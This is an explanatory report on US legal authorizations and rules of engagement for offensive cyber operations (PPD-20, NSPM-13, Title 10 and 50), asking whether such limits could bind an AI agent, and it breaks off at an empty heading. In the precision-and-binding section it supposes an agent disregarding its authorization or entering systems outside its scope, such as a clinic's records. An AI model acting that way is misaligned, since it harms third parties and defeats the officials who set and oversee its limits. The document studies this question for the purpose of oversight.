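# Legal authorization and rules of engagement for offensive cyber operations, and whether they can bind an AI agent

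## What an authorization for a cyber operation has to settle

In an offensive cyber operation, people acting for a state enter or disrupt someone else's computer systems without the owner's permission. Armed forces and intelligence services do this to cut an enemy's communications, take a propaganda site offline, or gain access they could use to do such things later. Before the operators start, someone with the power to do so issues an authorization, which is the legal or executive act that permits the operation and sets its limits. Those limits define the operation's scope, meaning the systems, effects, methods, places and period that the authorization covers.

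These documents were written for people. AI agents, systems that use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, can now make some of the choices that human operators used to make. It is an open question whether an authorization can be precise enough to settle what an agent may do when it chooses its own way into a network, and whether the agent would comply.

### How an operation proceeds

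Operators begin with reconnaissance, learning what they can from outside about which machines the target uses, who runs them, and which software faces the internet. They then gain access to a first system, often not the one they are after, and move from there to others using accounts and connections they find on the way. Once in a suitable position, they cause the intended effect and then withdraw, removing their tools or leaving some in place for later use. The intrusion path is the sequence of systems and accounts they pass through. Some of those systems may belong to neither the attacker nor the adversary. These are third-party systems, as are any other outsiders' systems that the operation affects.

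Real intrusions are less orderly than this. The University of Tulsa's *Understanding the Stages of the Cyber Kill Chain*, an introduction to a widely used model of the stages, lists the fixed sequence among the model's weaknesses. In practice, reconnaissance starts again after entry, which matters a good deal to anyone who drafts limits. In Google Cloud's *Targeted attack life cycle*, the intruder secures a foothold, then explores the network to learn its layout and locate interesting information, and then moves on to other systems. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, make the stronger claim that a powerful or tailored effect on a network takes substantial reconnaissance and preparation from inside it.

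US military doctrine gives further reasons why planners rarely know the whole path beforehand. The fullest public statement is the 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on cyberspace operations. (The Joint Chiefs revised it in December 2022, but the 2018 edition was the one available to the public, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023).) The Joint Chiefs warn that operators can lose their access at any time if someone changes the configuration of a machine along the way. Operators' tools also depend on assumptions about what they will find, sometimes as specific as a software version or a hardware serial number, and every assumption that intelligence cannot confirm adds risk. Effects can also spread between systems through links that planners had no way of seeing.

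The official who approves an operation usually decides before anyone knows every system it will touch. That official can approve a path in general terms and leave the rest to the operators, or approve each part of the path as the operators discover it. Approving it in parts takes time, and the operators may lose their access while they wait.

### Collecting information and causing an effect

The Joint Chiefs divide actions inside foreign networks into two kinds. Cyberspace exploitation covers gaining and keeping access, mapping networks, collecting information and placing tools for later use. Cyberspace attack covers actions that noticeably degrade, disrupt or destroy something, as well as manipulation of data or systems that leads to such a result in the physical world. These results are usually called cyber effects, a general term for the manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or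 destruction of systems, data, or things that systems control. Other documents, including the 2012 US presidential directive PPD-20, draw the line somewhat differently.

The distinction between collecting data and disrupting a system is clear at the end of an operation but much less clear earlier. A team planning to read a server's files and a team planning to shut it down may break into the same machines in the same order. The Joint Chiefs note that access sufficient for reading may not be enough for disabling. Much of the path is still the same, so operators authorized only to collect can lawfully come within a few commands of an effect that nobody has approved.

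### Title 10 and Title 50

American law adds a second division, easily confused with the first, between two titles of the US Code, which arranges federal statutes by subject. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers war and national defense, including the rules on intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Operations in DOD Policy and Plans* (2014) describes a tension between Title 10, which authorizes Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, to attack networks, and Title 50, which enables the National Security Agency to work with intelligence data. One officer heads both organisations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains.

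The title of the U.S. Code that governs an operation determines who must sign the authorization and whom the government must notify. If the operation is a covert action under Title 50, the President must determine that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must record this in a written finding unless immediate action is required. The congressional intelligence committees must also receive notice. These rules apply to cyber capabilities used as covert action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). The rules exempt "traditional military activities."

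Congress used that exemption in 2018, when it amended section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, so that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity. Cyber Command can therefore act in secret without a presidential finding, while the Secretary of Defense briefs the defense committees every quarter. The armed services committees oversee traditional military activities however sensitive they are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*.

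Title 10 and Title 50 do not neatly separate causing effects from collecting information, because military units also collect information and a covert action can cause an effect. Wall (2012), in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*, argued that the two titles support each other and proposed a test based on the chain of command. Under this test, an operation under military command, on an execute order from the Secretary of Defense, is a military operation and not an intelligence activity. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) goes further and treats the supposed divide as obsolete, because modern operations mix attack, collection and information operations, and because the Secretary may collect intelligence under both titles. On this account, the belief in a strict line has mostly produced quarrels between agencies.

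Military doctrine is close to Wall's view. The Joint Chiefs classify a mission as offensive or defensive by the intent of whoever orders it, and expressly not by the operators' actions. An operator therefore cannot tell from the typed commands alone which legal regime governs them. Neither could an AI agent, unless its instructions included that information.

The statute settles rather little about scope. The Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* recounts how Congress has repeatedly legislated in this area, and the resulting provisions differ even on approval. In the defense act for fiscal year 2012, Congress affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct offensive operations "upon direction by the President". Under section 394, which dates from 2015, the Secretary of Defense conducts them "when appropriately authorized", but the section does not specify in general who authorizes them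 or how. It also disclaims any intent to authorize specific operations.

### Four layers of limits

International law also applies between states, whatever their own statutes permit. It includes the law of armed conflict, which requires distinction (between military and civilian targets) and proportionality (of expected civilian harm to military advantage). The Tallinn Manual, a study by a group of legal experts, examines how these requirements and international law's peacetime rules apply to computer networks.

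Domestic authorization comes next: constitutions, statutes and executive directives that determine which organ of the state may act and on whose approval.

Military orders and rules of engagement come below that. Rules of engagement are orders that set when, how and against what forces may act within an authorization. The Joint Chiefs say every US offensive mission requires a coordinated military order and attention to scope, rules of engagement and measurable objectives. Such an order may permit much less than the law does, for instance only actions likely to cause low or no collateral effects.

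The last layer is what the operator has at the keyboard. The Joint Chiefs want clear orders that give operators their constraints (what they must do), restraints (what they must not do) and authorities. For an AI agent, this layer is the text of its instructions and whatever its software and network connections allow it to reach.

An operation permitted on one layer may still be prohibited on another. Before approving an operation, US commanders obtain a collateral-effects review, which estimates what it will do to people and systems other than the target. The Joint Chiefs treat this review as a matter of policy, separate from the proportionality analysis under the law of war, and an operation that passes the review must still pass that analysis where it applies. Information can also get lost as an approval is passed down to the operator. A lawyer may have approved an operation on the understanding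 that a certain network stays untouched, but if nobody writes that condition into the operator's instructions, it will not limit what the operator does.

### Six questions for any authorization

Whatever layer a limit belongs to, a usable authorization has to answer the following.

1. **Which targets?** A target may be a physical machine, a network address or an online identity, and these can come apart: an address can pass to a new user, and one machine can serve many. US planners keep a folder on each target with such details as its address, hardware and software. They enter approved targets on a target list, the record of what forces may act against, with any restrictions on each entry.

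2. **Which effects?** The Joint Chiefs define these in terms that a planner can fill in with numbers. To degrade a target is to reduce it by a stated percentage of capacity. To disrupt it is to deny it completely but temporarily, normally with a start and a stop time. To destroy it is to deny it irreparably. It also matters whether the operators can end the effect themselves or lose control of it once it has begun.

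3. **Which third-party systems?** Passing through a stranger's computer and disabling it are different intrusions, and permission for one need not include the other. An authorization may name the systems that operators can use, describe them by type, or say nothing.

4. **Which places and period?** In cyberspace "there is no stateless maneuver space", as the Joint Chiefs put it: every machine on the path stands in some country, and operators may have to pass through without that country's knowledge. A war zone does not supply a boundary either, since Congress has affirmed in the U.S. Code that military cyber operations may take place short of hostilities and in areas where there are none. The authorities that operators need may also change from one phase of an operation to the next.

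5. **Who approves?** Officials at the highest levels of government have traditionally kept the power to launch cyber effects, DefenseScoop reported. They can also delegate it, which means granting a lower official the power to approve operations within stated limits. Delegation saves time, and it makes the wording of those limits more important.

6. **What happens when the operation leaves its limits?** Someone has to notice, and the operators have to know whether to stop, report, undo what they did or carry on while they wait for an answer. Because higher-order effects are hard to predict, the Joint Chiefs advise more planning of alternatives in advance. That helps with the surprises that planners can imagine.

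### An invented example

In a fictitious case, State A wants to disable a command server for 72 hours. A hostile military intelligence service rents the server from a commercial hosting company in country C. The likely intrusion path runs through a private household's router in country B and then through the administration console that the hosting company's staff use to manage customers' servers. The command server shares a physical machine with 40 other customers, including a clinic.

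### Precision and binding force

Suppose State A gives the job to an AI agent, and the agent ends up in a system that State A's officials never had in mind. This could happen in two ways.

The text may be too imprecise to settle the matter. Its precision depends partly on whether the drafters used rules or standards. A rule specifies a fact, such as an address or the time a disruption must stop, while a standard requires judgment about terms like "proportionate", "likely" or "low levels of collateral effects". Rules are easy to check, but they handle unforeseen changes badly. If the order permits the use of one named router and the household replaces it, the agent has no permitted way in, even though the new router may be just as harmless to use. An order that permits "such systems as are necessary" covers the new router, but it may also cover many other systems, and it leaves the agent to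 decide which.

An agent may also disregard an authorization that did settle the matter. In that case the authorization has failed to bind the agent, and better drafting will not necessarily fix that. With human operators, a state can rely on training, discipline and the threat of punishment, and the Joint Chiefs hold commanders accountable for what their personnel do in cyberspace. Punishment has no obvious equivalent for an agent. Its compliance depends on how its developers trained it and on the technical barriers around it, so evidence that an authorization can bind it has to come from observing how agents behave when they have a reason to cross their limits.

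Vague wording makes the second problem harder to study. An agent that opens the clinic's records has broken the order "do not enter any other customer's files". But if the order was "avoid unnecessary harm", the agent may have ignored it or applied it with bad judgment, and an investigator with only a log of its actions would have trouble telling which.

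## The 2012 US directive on cyber operations, PPD-20

On 16 October 2012 President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20, which set out when US agencies could break into or disrupt other people's computers and whose approval they needed first. The directive, titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, is eighteen pages long and marked top secret. At first the public had only the White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013), which briefly described its general aims. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked the whole document later that year. Lin (2022), in *President Biden’s Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, calls it the first known White House statement on the subject, though the directive's opening lines name a predecessor from July 2004.

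The directive stayed classified after the leak, so serving officials could not discuss it in public. Some outsiders were cautious too. Chesney, for example, explained the policy five years later in *Offensive Cyber Operations and the Interagency Process* (2018) but declined to quote the directive or link to it. Much of the debate over PPD-20 therefore did not refer to its wording, and some of the complaints matched the text only loosely.

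### How the category determines the approval

The White House sorts operations by whether the owner of the system has agreed and by what the operation is for.

| Category | What it covers | Whose approval |
|---|---|---|
| Network defense | Protecting a system with its owner's consent, without entering anyone else's | Outside the directive |
| Cyber collection | Entering systems without permission, mainly to gather intelligence, while trying to stay undetected | Existing intelligence procedures; the President if significant consequences are reasonably likely |
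| Defensive cyber effects operations | Causing or enabling effects outside US government networks to counter a threat or attack | Existing chain of command after coordination with other agencies; the President for significant consequences or effects inside the United States, with an emergency exception |
| Offensive cyber effects operations | Causing or enabling any other effects outside those networks | As for defensive operations, without the emergency exception |

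PPD-20, like the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, distinguishes defensive from offensive operations by their purpose. Disabling a rented server abroad is defensive if done to stop an attack in progress, but offensive if done to weaken an adversary before a crisis.

Collection is harder to separate from the two effects categories. It covers operations whose "primary purpose" is intelligence, including information that may serve later operations, while the effects categories cover operations intended to produce an effect or "enable" one. Both descriptions fit a team that plants a tool on a server, reads files with it for a year, and keeps it there in case the server has to be taken down. Under the definitions, this counts as collection if its primary purpose is intelligence, but someone has to decide whether it is.

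An agency that wanted fewer reviewers had a reason to classify an operation as collection, since collection stayed under existing procedures and was exempt from the directive's rule on foreign consent. NSA lawyers had already defined collection broadly. Their undated training slides, *CNO Legal Authorities*, treat gaining access "for possible later" attack as a form of network exploitation, the older name for collection.

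### Significant consequences

Any operation "reasonably likely" to have significant consequences needs the President's specific approval. The White House defines these as deaths, significant property damage, significant retaliation against the United States, serious harm to US foreign policy, or a serious impact on the US economy. This requirement is broader than the directive's other rules. It covers intelligence collection, as well as cyber operations by law enforcement and the Secret Service that those rules mostly do not cover.

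Loss of life is the only item close to a clear rule, since one death is enough. The others depend on what counts as significant or serious, and retaliation and diplomatic harm also depend on how a foreign government responds once it discovers the operation. Economic harm to foreigners does not count by itself. In the invented example, if State A worked under PPD-20, a day's outage for the 40 other customers would count only if it killed someone, significantly damaged property, or led to serious trouble with country C or another government.

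Readers have disagreed about how broad the definition is. CyberScoop's *Trump administration may throw out the approval process for cyberwarfare* gives the shutdown of a power grid as a clear case, but reports that experts would also include deleting data or destructively corrupting software. The broader reading seems to require counting data as property, a term the directive does not define.

The head of the agency that wants to conduct the operation decides whether such consequences are reasonably likely. Other agencies can object during coordination, but the text does not give them a part in the decision.

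### Consent from other countries

The rule on foreign consent also sent operations to the President. Before an effects operation, the United States must obtain consent from each country where it expects effects, and from each country that hosts US computers used in the operation. The White House allows three exceptions:

1. The President has approved a military action, and the Secretary of Defense has ordered it, on terms that allow operations without consent. Agencies must still coordinate on targets, geographic areas, levels of effect and degrees of risk.
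2. The operation is defensive and falls under the right of self-defense in international law. The United States then notifies the country afterwards, as far as secrecy and foreign policy permit.
3. The President grants an exception on the recommendation of the Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials meet, and where appropriate of the Principals Committee, where their heads meet. The need and the expected results must be high relative to the risks.

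A government cannot realistically ask an adversary for permission to disrupt its servers, so nearly every offensive operation abroad would have needed a presidential decision under the first or third exception, however small its effects. This may explain why Nextgov's *Trump’s Looser Reins on Offensive Cyber Get Positive Reviews from Army* (2018) reported that offensive operations required White House approval in most cases, even though the threshold of significant consequences alone would suggest that fewer needed it.

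In the invented example, State A expects an effect in country C, so it must get C's consent or use an exception. Country B, where the household router is located, hosts none of State A's computers, so State A doesn't need B's consent if its operators expect no effect there.

The directive requires "all reasonable efforts" to find out who owns the targets and related infrastructure, where they are, and which people the operation could affect. But what counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances at the time. An operator who comes across the router halfway through an intrusion, and might lose access, could plausibly claim to have met this requirement after very little checking.

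### Acting without prior approval

The Secretary of Defense, and other agency heads with the necessary legal authority, may order an Emergency Cyber Action when there is no time to obtain the President's approval. This power covers only defensive operations against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack. The agency head must find the action necessary in self-defense to prevent imminent deaths, or lasting national damage to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or a military mission. Network defense and law enforcement must be inadequate or too slow, and there must be no previously approved measure that suits the case better. The action must be nonlethal, lawful, and no larger or longer than needed to counter the threat. Agency heads coordinate with other departments if they can, and report to the President as soon as feasible.

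An emergency action must also be reasonably likely *not* to have significant consequences, whereas the ordinary rule requires the President's approval for operations that are reasonably likely to have them. So if analysts cannot tell whether a disruption will spread to a hospital's network, an agency head could decide that it does not need the President's approval under the ordinary rule, because nobody has shown that serious harm is likely, but could not honestly certify it as safe enough for an emergency action.

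The condition also prevents agencies from using the emergency power to avoid the main approval rule. The power most clearly applies to defensive operations with effects inside the United States, which otherwise need the President's approval regardless of size. Agencies must meet additional conditions even for these operations.

PPD-20 has no instruction for operators to stop, report or continue when they meet something unexpected during an operation. The emergency power belongs to the heads of departments. Operators would have had to look to their agencies' existing procedures and their military orders.

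### The six policy criteria

PPD-20 lists six criteria for officials to consider when a proposal raises policy questions. The first is impact, for which officials compare the threat, or the benefit of acting, with what other approaches could achieve. The second is risk, including the risk of losing intelligence, provoking retaliation, making the internet less stable, and setting precedents that other states might follow. The third is methods, meaning how intrusive, timely and effective the proposed technique is. The fourth, geography and identity, covers where the operation and its effects will occur, who owns and uses the networks, and who the adversary is. The fifth is transparency, which covers whether to notify owners and host countries or seek their consent, and what to tell the public. The sixth, authorities and civil liberties, covers the available legal powers and possible effects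 in the United States or on US persons.

The criteria have no weights or minimum values, so two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same proposal and both cite the list correctly. The criteria can guide a committee's discussion, but an operator with a live connection could not use them to decide whether to enter the next machine.

The directive partly remedies the vagueness of its standards by requiring policy decisions to be broad and to include reasons, so that they can guide later proposals with the same operational and risk parameters. Such precedents might over time have turned the standards into something closer to rules. Any that officials produced are presumably classified.

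### Effects on the way to the target

Breaking into a computer nearly always changes something on it. PPD-20 defines any "manipulation" of a computer or its data as a cyber effect, with no minimum size, so much ordinary digital espionage could have counted as an effects operation. The directive avoids this by including in its definition of collection any activities "essential and inherent" to enabling it, such as avoiding detection, even if they cause effects. An operation therefore still counts as collection when the operator erases a log entry to hide the intrusion, even though this destroys data on someone else's machine.

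Jones, in *The spy who pwned me*, a history of state hacking, concludes that espionage under this definition will often amount to attack, but be subject only to the weaker legal regime for spying. The directive gives him some support, because its express commitment to international law mentions defensive and offensive effects operations but not collection. Still, his conclusion goes further than the wording. The definition covers only effects that are both essential and inherent, and collection that is reasonably likely to have significant consequences still requires the President's approval.

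How much the phrase allows depends on who interprets it. Erasing one's own traces is an easy case. Switching off a machine's antivirus software for a night is harder, because the software might have caught other intruders. The NSA's slides also count forcing a target to use a different communication system as an enabling activity, which could mean shutting down a service that other people rely on. The shutdown may be essential if the agency has no other way to listen, but it is doubtful that disabling a service is inherent to collecting intelligence. PPD-20 has no test for "essential" or "inherent", so the judgment would often fall to the operator, who knows the network best but also has the most reason to think the next step essential.

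The other passage about the path excludes "simple transit" from the directive, meaning data or commands that pass through networks without creating effects on them, as ordinary internet traffic does. The internet may route a command through equipment in several countries, and seeking consent from each of them would not be feasible.

The household router in the invented example is different because the operators have to take control of it before it will relay their commands. If they guess the password and change the settings, they have manipulated it. On a strict reading, the transit is then no longer simple, the router is part of an effects operation, and State A has to consider consent from country B. On a looser reading, any effect is too slight to count because the household's connection works as it did before, and the directive does not apply to that part of the path.

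The exclusion for transit is also hard to apply in advance because it depends on whether effects actually occur. Elsewhere the directive refers to effects that are intended, likely or expected, which operators can assess beforehand. If the router is old and crashes under the extra load, the exclusion no longer covers what the operators did, and they find this out only afterwards. An AI agent choosing among fifty such routers would need to know how much it may change on each one and how confident it must be that none will fail, but PPD-20 specifies neither.

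### Delay, and what the reviews caught

The most common complaint about PPD-20 was that it made decisions too slow. In *National Security Decision-Making in the Age of Technology*, Corn (2021), a former chief lawyer of Cyber Command, describes deliberations that took months to years and calls the process "notorious for reinforcing indecision". He quotes Brigadier General Alexus Grynkewich of the Joint Staff, who said that proposals had to go up through three levels of committee and that "anyone could stop the process at any point". Critics told CyberScoop in 2018 that the directive was confusing and that even reasonable plans were delayed or rejected.

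PPD-20 requires agencies to coordinate, has a working group take up policy disputes, and sends unresolved conflicts to the Deputies and Principals Committees. It does not give each agency a veto, but it sets no deadline at any stage, so an agency could block a proposal by continuing to object. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, mostly blamed how the Obama administration ran the process. In CyberScoop's *Debate erupts at news the White House may scale back DOD cyber-ops*, he agreed that decisions had come too slowly, but said this was because the State Department would not change its position and the White House would not overrule it.

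Defenders of the reviews pointed to conflicts that a military commander may not see. Intelligence officials worried that an easily detected military attack could expose their spying, since a victim is more likely to find every team in a network when there are several. Chesney (2018), in *Should Interagency Vetting of Defense Department Cyber Operations Be Reduced?*, describes a related dispute from the war against the Islamic State, when commanders wanted to shut down communications that the intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading. He adds that effects in a third country raise diplomatic and legal questions, and that the friction "exists for a reason". Jason Healey, a former White House official, warned in CyberScoop's *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations* that under looser control, operators could also hit the wrong target, set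 off a cascade, or attack during a negotiation they know nothing about.

Most of these witnesses had worked inside the system or wanted something from it. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, defended the directive in HuffPost's *Trump Reverses Obama-Era Rules On Cyberattacks* as necessary "rules of the road" but conceded that it was not perfect. The two accounts are compatible, and it seems likely that the reviews were slow and that they caught some real conflicts. The operations that reviewers delayed or stopped remain secret, so no outsider can tell how often a delay prevented harm.

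Some proposals would have kept the protection but taken less time. Borghard and Lonergan, in *What Do the Trump Administration’s Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, suggested standing rules of engagement for Cyber Command. Agencies could then raise their concerns once, while drafting the rules, which would reduce the friction over each operation. Lin wanted a clear division between operations that need the President's approval and those that do not. For example, the President would have to approve any operation that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's nuclear command and control. That test is easier to apply than "significant consequences", though an operator would still have to recognize that a particular computer belongs to such a system.

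President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with a policy that allowed more delegation to the Defense Department. PPD-20's term "cyber effects operations" appears again in the US memorandum of August 2026, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*.

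## The 2018 US delegation to the Defense Department, NSPM-13, and persistent engagement

National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, or NSPM-13, replaced PPD-20 in August 2018. It lets the Secretary of Defense approve operations that previously needed a White House decision. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that the approval process was "frozen solid" when he arrived, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. NSPM-13 is classified and its text has never become public, so outsiders know it from officials' remarks, people who have read it or worked under it, and related statutes.

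### What is known, and on whose word

The most authoritative description of NSPM-13 is one sentence by Paul Ney, then general counsel of the Defense Department. In *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, Ney (2020) said that the memorandum allows for the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. Journalists, scholars and members of Congress have since repeated this almost word for word, so their agreement is only weak confirmation of his account.

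Corn, the former Cyber Command lawyer, wrote in 2021 that NSPM-13 reinforces each delegation with "a coordination and approval process run by the delegee, not the NSC", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Are DOD's rules of engagement in cyberspace too limited?* (2025). (The NSC is the National Security Council, whose committees reviewed proposals under PPD-20.) DefenseScoop adds that the memorandum has procedures to keep agencies' operations from interfering with each other. In the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Letter to Joseph R. Biden, President of the United States* (2022), the co-chairs of that congressional commission wrote that other departments can also use the process, and that it covers defensive as well as offensive operations.

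The President keeps some decisions. Lin quotes a member of the Joint Staff who said in 2018 that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level", and reports hearing the same from others familiar with the drafting. None of them has publicly listed those decisions.

Ney said that his lawyers check operations against both the President's specific authorizations and the "generally applicable" NSPM-13, which suggests that the memorandum sets out a procedure and that the President grants particular powers separately. A December 2019 law, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, supports this reading. It requires the Secretary to notify the armed services committees within 15 days of any delegation from the President, and within 15 days of approving a concept of operations (a general plan for carrying out a mission) under that delegation. Congress would hardly have required notice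 of any delegation if NSPM-13 had handed over all the powers at once. So there are probably at least three levels, with the memorandum at the top, then individual delegations, then the concepts of operations that the Secretary approves under each.

Nobody has publicly explained what makes an authority "well-defined". The best clue is the notice the Secretary must give the committees about each concept of operations, which must cover the authorized activities, the military objectives, the countries where forces may use the authority, and the relevant orders. An authorization with those four items would settle some of what any authorization must, such as where forces may operate and, roughly, what effects they may cause. The law does not require the notice to describe third-party systems or explain what happens when an operation exceeds its limits, though a delegation could cover both.

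Even the list of countries is less exact than it looks. In the invented example, it would have to include country C, where the command server is. Country B contains only the household router on the way to that server. It is unclear whether forces "exercise" an authority in B by taking over the router, and the law does not define the word.

### The 17-month wait

For more than a year, Congress had to oversee operations without seeing the policy that governed them. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and its cyber subcommittee, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to the President in February 2019 asking for the memorandum. After months without an answer, Congress demanded it in the annual defense act, which the President signed that December. Representative Jim Langevin, one of the letter's four signers, said the administration took over 17 months to provide the documents,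 MeriTalk reported.

After reading the memorandum, Langevin said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". His view carries some weight because he had criticized the delay, but he did not describe the checks. He also asked the administration for measures of success "beyond simply the number of operations conducted".

Officials still mostly give numbers. In April 2025 Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting commander of Cyber Command, told senators that NSPM-13 had increased the ability to carry out operations "tenfold". A year later his successor, General Josh Rudd, reported over 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). The command also defends networks and supports other forces, so that figure cannot be read as a count of offensive operations. Neither number shows whether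 the operations stayed within their limits.

### The statutes around the memorandum

Congress passed the defense act for fiscal year 2019 in the same month that Trump issued NSPM-13. The act forms the public part of the framework, together with earlier and later provisions. The public part includes two provisions from different years that are both numbered 1642.

| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
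| Section 1636, fiscal 2019 act | Declares a policy of using all instruments of national power, including offensive cyber capabilities, to deter and respond to serious cyber attacks by foreign powers |
| Section 1642, fiscal 2019 act | Supports "active defense" against Russia, China, North Korea and Iran |
| Section 394 of Title 10 | Treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities |
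| Section 395 of Title 10 | Requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours after a sensitive operation |
| Section 1642, fiscal 2020 act | Requires notice within 15 days of delegations and of concepts of operations approved under them |
| Section 1644, fiscal 2020 act | Requires a yearly report on named operations that caused effects |

Section 1636 covers only fairly serious attacks. The foreign power must intend to cause casualties, significantly disrupt democratic society or government, threaten the military's command or supporting industry, or achieve an effect that is comparable to an armed attack or endangers a vital interest. The section directs the government to plan and develop responses to such attacks but does not authorize any particular response.

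The active-defense provision is closer to an authorization. The "National Command Authority" (here presumably the President) must determine that one of the four countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the US government or people in cyberspace. Attempts to influence elections count. The Authority may then authorize the Secretary, acting through the head of Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat, and deter such attacks".

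By naming four countries, the provision sets a rule, but almost everything else in it is a standard. An official can check whether a campaign comes from Iran if the intelligence is good, but must use judgment to decide whether the campaign is "systematic" or a response is "proportional." The provision also restricts whose attacks the United States may answer more tightly than where it may act. "Foreign cyberspace" includes a server that Russian intelligence rents in an allied country and the household router in country B.

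Readers disagree about how much the provision adds. DefenseScoop describes it as essentially an authorization to use force in cyberspace. Ney said, more mildly, that Congress had "expressed support" for such operations. His reading fits the text better, because Congress wrote that it did not intend to limit the Secretary's existing authority. The United States can therefore act against a country other than the four named if it has another legal basis, and Ney thinks the Constitution gives the President ample power to order military cyber operations in the nation's defense.

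Congress later authorized operations against adversaries not on the list. A provision of December 2022 lets the President authorize operations against a comparable campaign by any foreign power if the campaign targets the government or critical infrastructure. The provision omits the words "appropriate and proportional". A year later Congress allowed operations in cyberspace against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the border.

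Section 394 defines a clandestine operation broadly. The President or the Secretary must have authorized it, and it must serve a military plan approved in anticipation of hostilities or "as directed", defend against attacks or malicious activity aimed at the United States or its military networks, or support information operations. The definition includes "associated preparatory actions", and another part of the section affirms that forces may operate to prepare the environment. Operators can therefore break into a network and wait there long before anyone has decided whether to cause an effect.

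The main US computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids access without authorization. It exempts lawful police and intelligence activities but does not mention the armed forces. Ney tried to close this gap by arguing that Congress wrote the act to protect government computers and banks from hackers, and that it would be unreasonable to apply it to properly authorized operations abroad. His argument depends on the operation being "properly authorized", so it would give much less protection to an operator who exceeded the authorization.

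### When Congress must hear of an operation

Section 395, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, has the most detailed risk test in the public framework. The armed forces must intend a cyber effect against a terrorist organization or a country, outside publicly acknowledged hostilities. The operation is sensitive if officials rate any of the following as medium or high:

- the collateral effects that they estimated beforehand, or those that actually result
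- the gain or loss of intelligence
- the probability of political retaliation
- the probability that someone detects the operation when the planners want it to stay hidden

The Secretary can also designate other operations as sensitive.

Officials can apply this test more consistently than PPD-20's "significant consequences", because they already produce such ratings while planning. The test is still only as exact as the rating scale, and the statute does not define "medium". It does not cover operations that only gain access or collect information, because their planners intend no effect.

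The separate mention of actual collateral effects partly covers surprises. If planners rated the disruption of the command server as low-risk, but the operators crashed the physical machine and took the clinic offline, the Secretary would still have to tell Congress if the actual damage was medium or high. But this duty arises after the operation and rests with the Secretary, so it does not cover what the operators should do when they realize the machine is failing.

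The yearly report also covers past operations. It must identify "the infrastructures on which such operations occurred", along with the affected countries and the methods. The notice given under a delegation need not describe the intrusion path beforehand, but Congress requires an account of at least part of it afterward, so someone has to keep a record detailed enough to supply that account.

### Persistent engagement and defend forward

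NSPM-13 accompanied a change of strategy. Under "defend forward", US forces try to disrupt malicious activity at or near its source, before it reaches American networks. They do this through "persistent engagement", which means continuously contesting adversaries wherever they operate. The United States adopted persistent engagement in 2018, according to Just Security's *The Defense Department’s Measured Take on International Law in Cyberspace*.

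The argument for persistent engagement, as Ney presents it, is that networks are interconnected, so adversaries are always within reach of one another. The doctrine calls this "constant contact". Defenders have no border to hold and no quiet period in which to wait. If they act only after an intruder has arrived, the intruder chooses the time and place. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, considered a force defending inside its own networks to have already lost the initiative. This reasoning is the basis for the "strategic necessity to operate continuously".

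The first part of this is hard to dispute, since the internet does put distant rivals in contact. The conclusion also assumes that disrupting adversaries abroad leaves them with less time or ability to attack, and doesn't just teach them which tools the United States has. Whether it does is an empirical question, and most of the evidence is secret.

### Why continuous activity favors standing authority

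A government that conducts a few large operations a year can review each one, but persistent engagement makes this much harder. Cyber Command's 8,000 missions in 2025 averaged about 22 a day. If only one in 20 had needed its own decision from a White House committee, the committee would have had to make more than one decision a day.

Timing also matters, because the chance to act against a server is gone once the adversary moves to a new one. Ney said the Defense Department had to develop, review and approve operations at "warp-speed". Planners of a continuous campaign often cannot describe the next operation in advance, because it depends on what the adversary does.

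The alternative is a standing authority, under which a senior official approves a class of operations once and a lower official approves each operation that fits. The class might be temporary disruption of a named adversary's servers in listed countries during a given period. The senior official no longer reviews each operation's path, so any protection for third parties has to come from the authority's wording or the lower official's judgment.

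The delegation under NSPM-13 seems to be only partial. A former military cyber official told DefenseScoop that the framework suits one-off operations better than sustained campaigns, because Cyber Command still has to coordinate with other agencies. If something happens at night or on a weekend, when most civilian officials are away, the command may have to choose between breaking the framework and waiting. Congress has also asked the Defense Department to assess regularly whether the commander of Cyber Command needs more delegated power, so the delegation to the Secretary evidently did not settle how far down the chain of command authority should be delegated.

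Lawyers still review individual proposals. Ney's list of their questions includes what the target system is used for, where it is, which civilians the effects might reach, and "How will we access it?" A human team can usually give at least a provisional answer to the last question. If an AI agent is to find its own way in, the team can only describe beforehand what the agent may try, and the lawyer has to judge every path that description allows.

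### The operation against the Internet Research Agency

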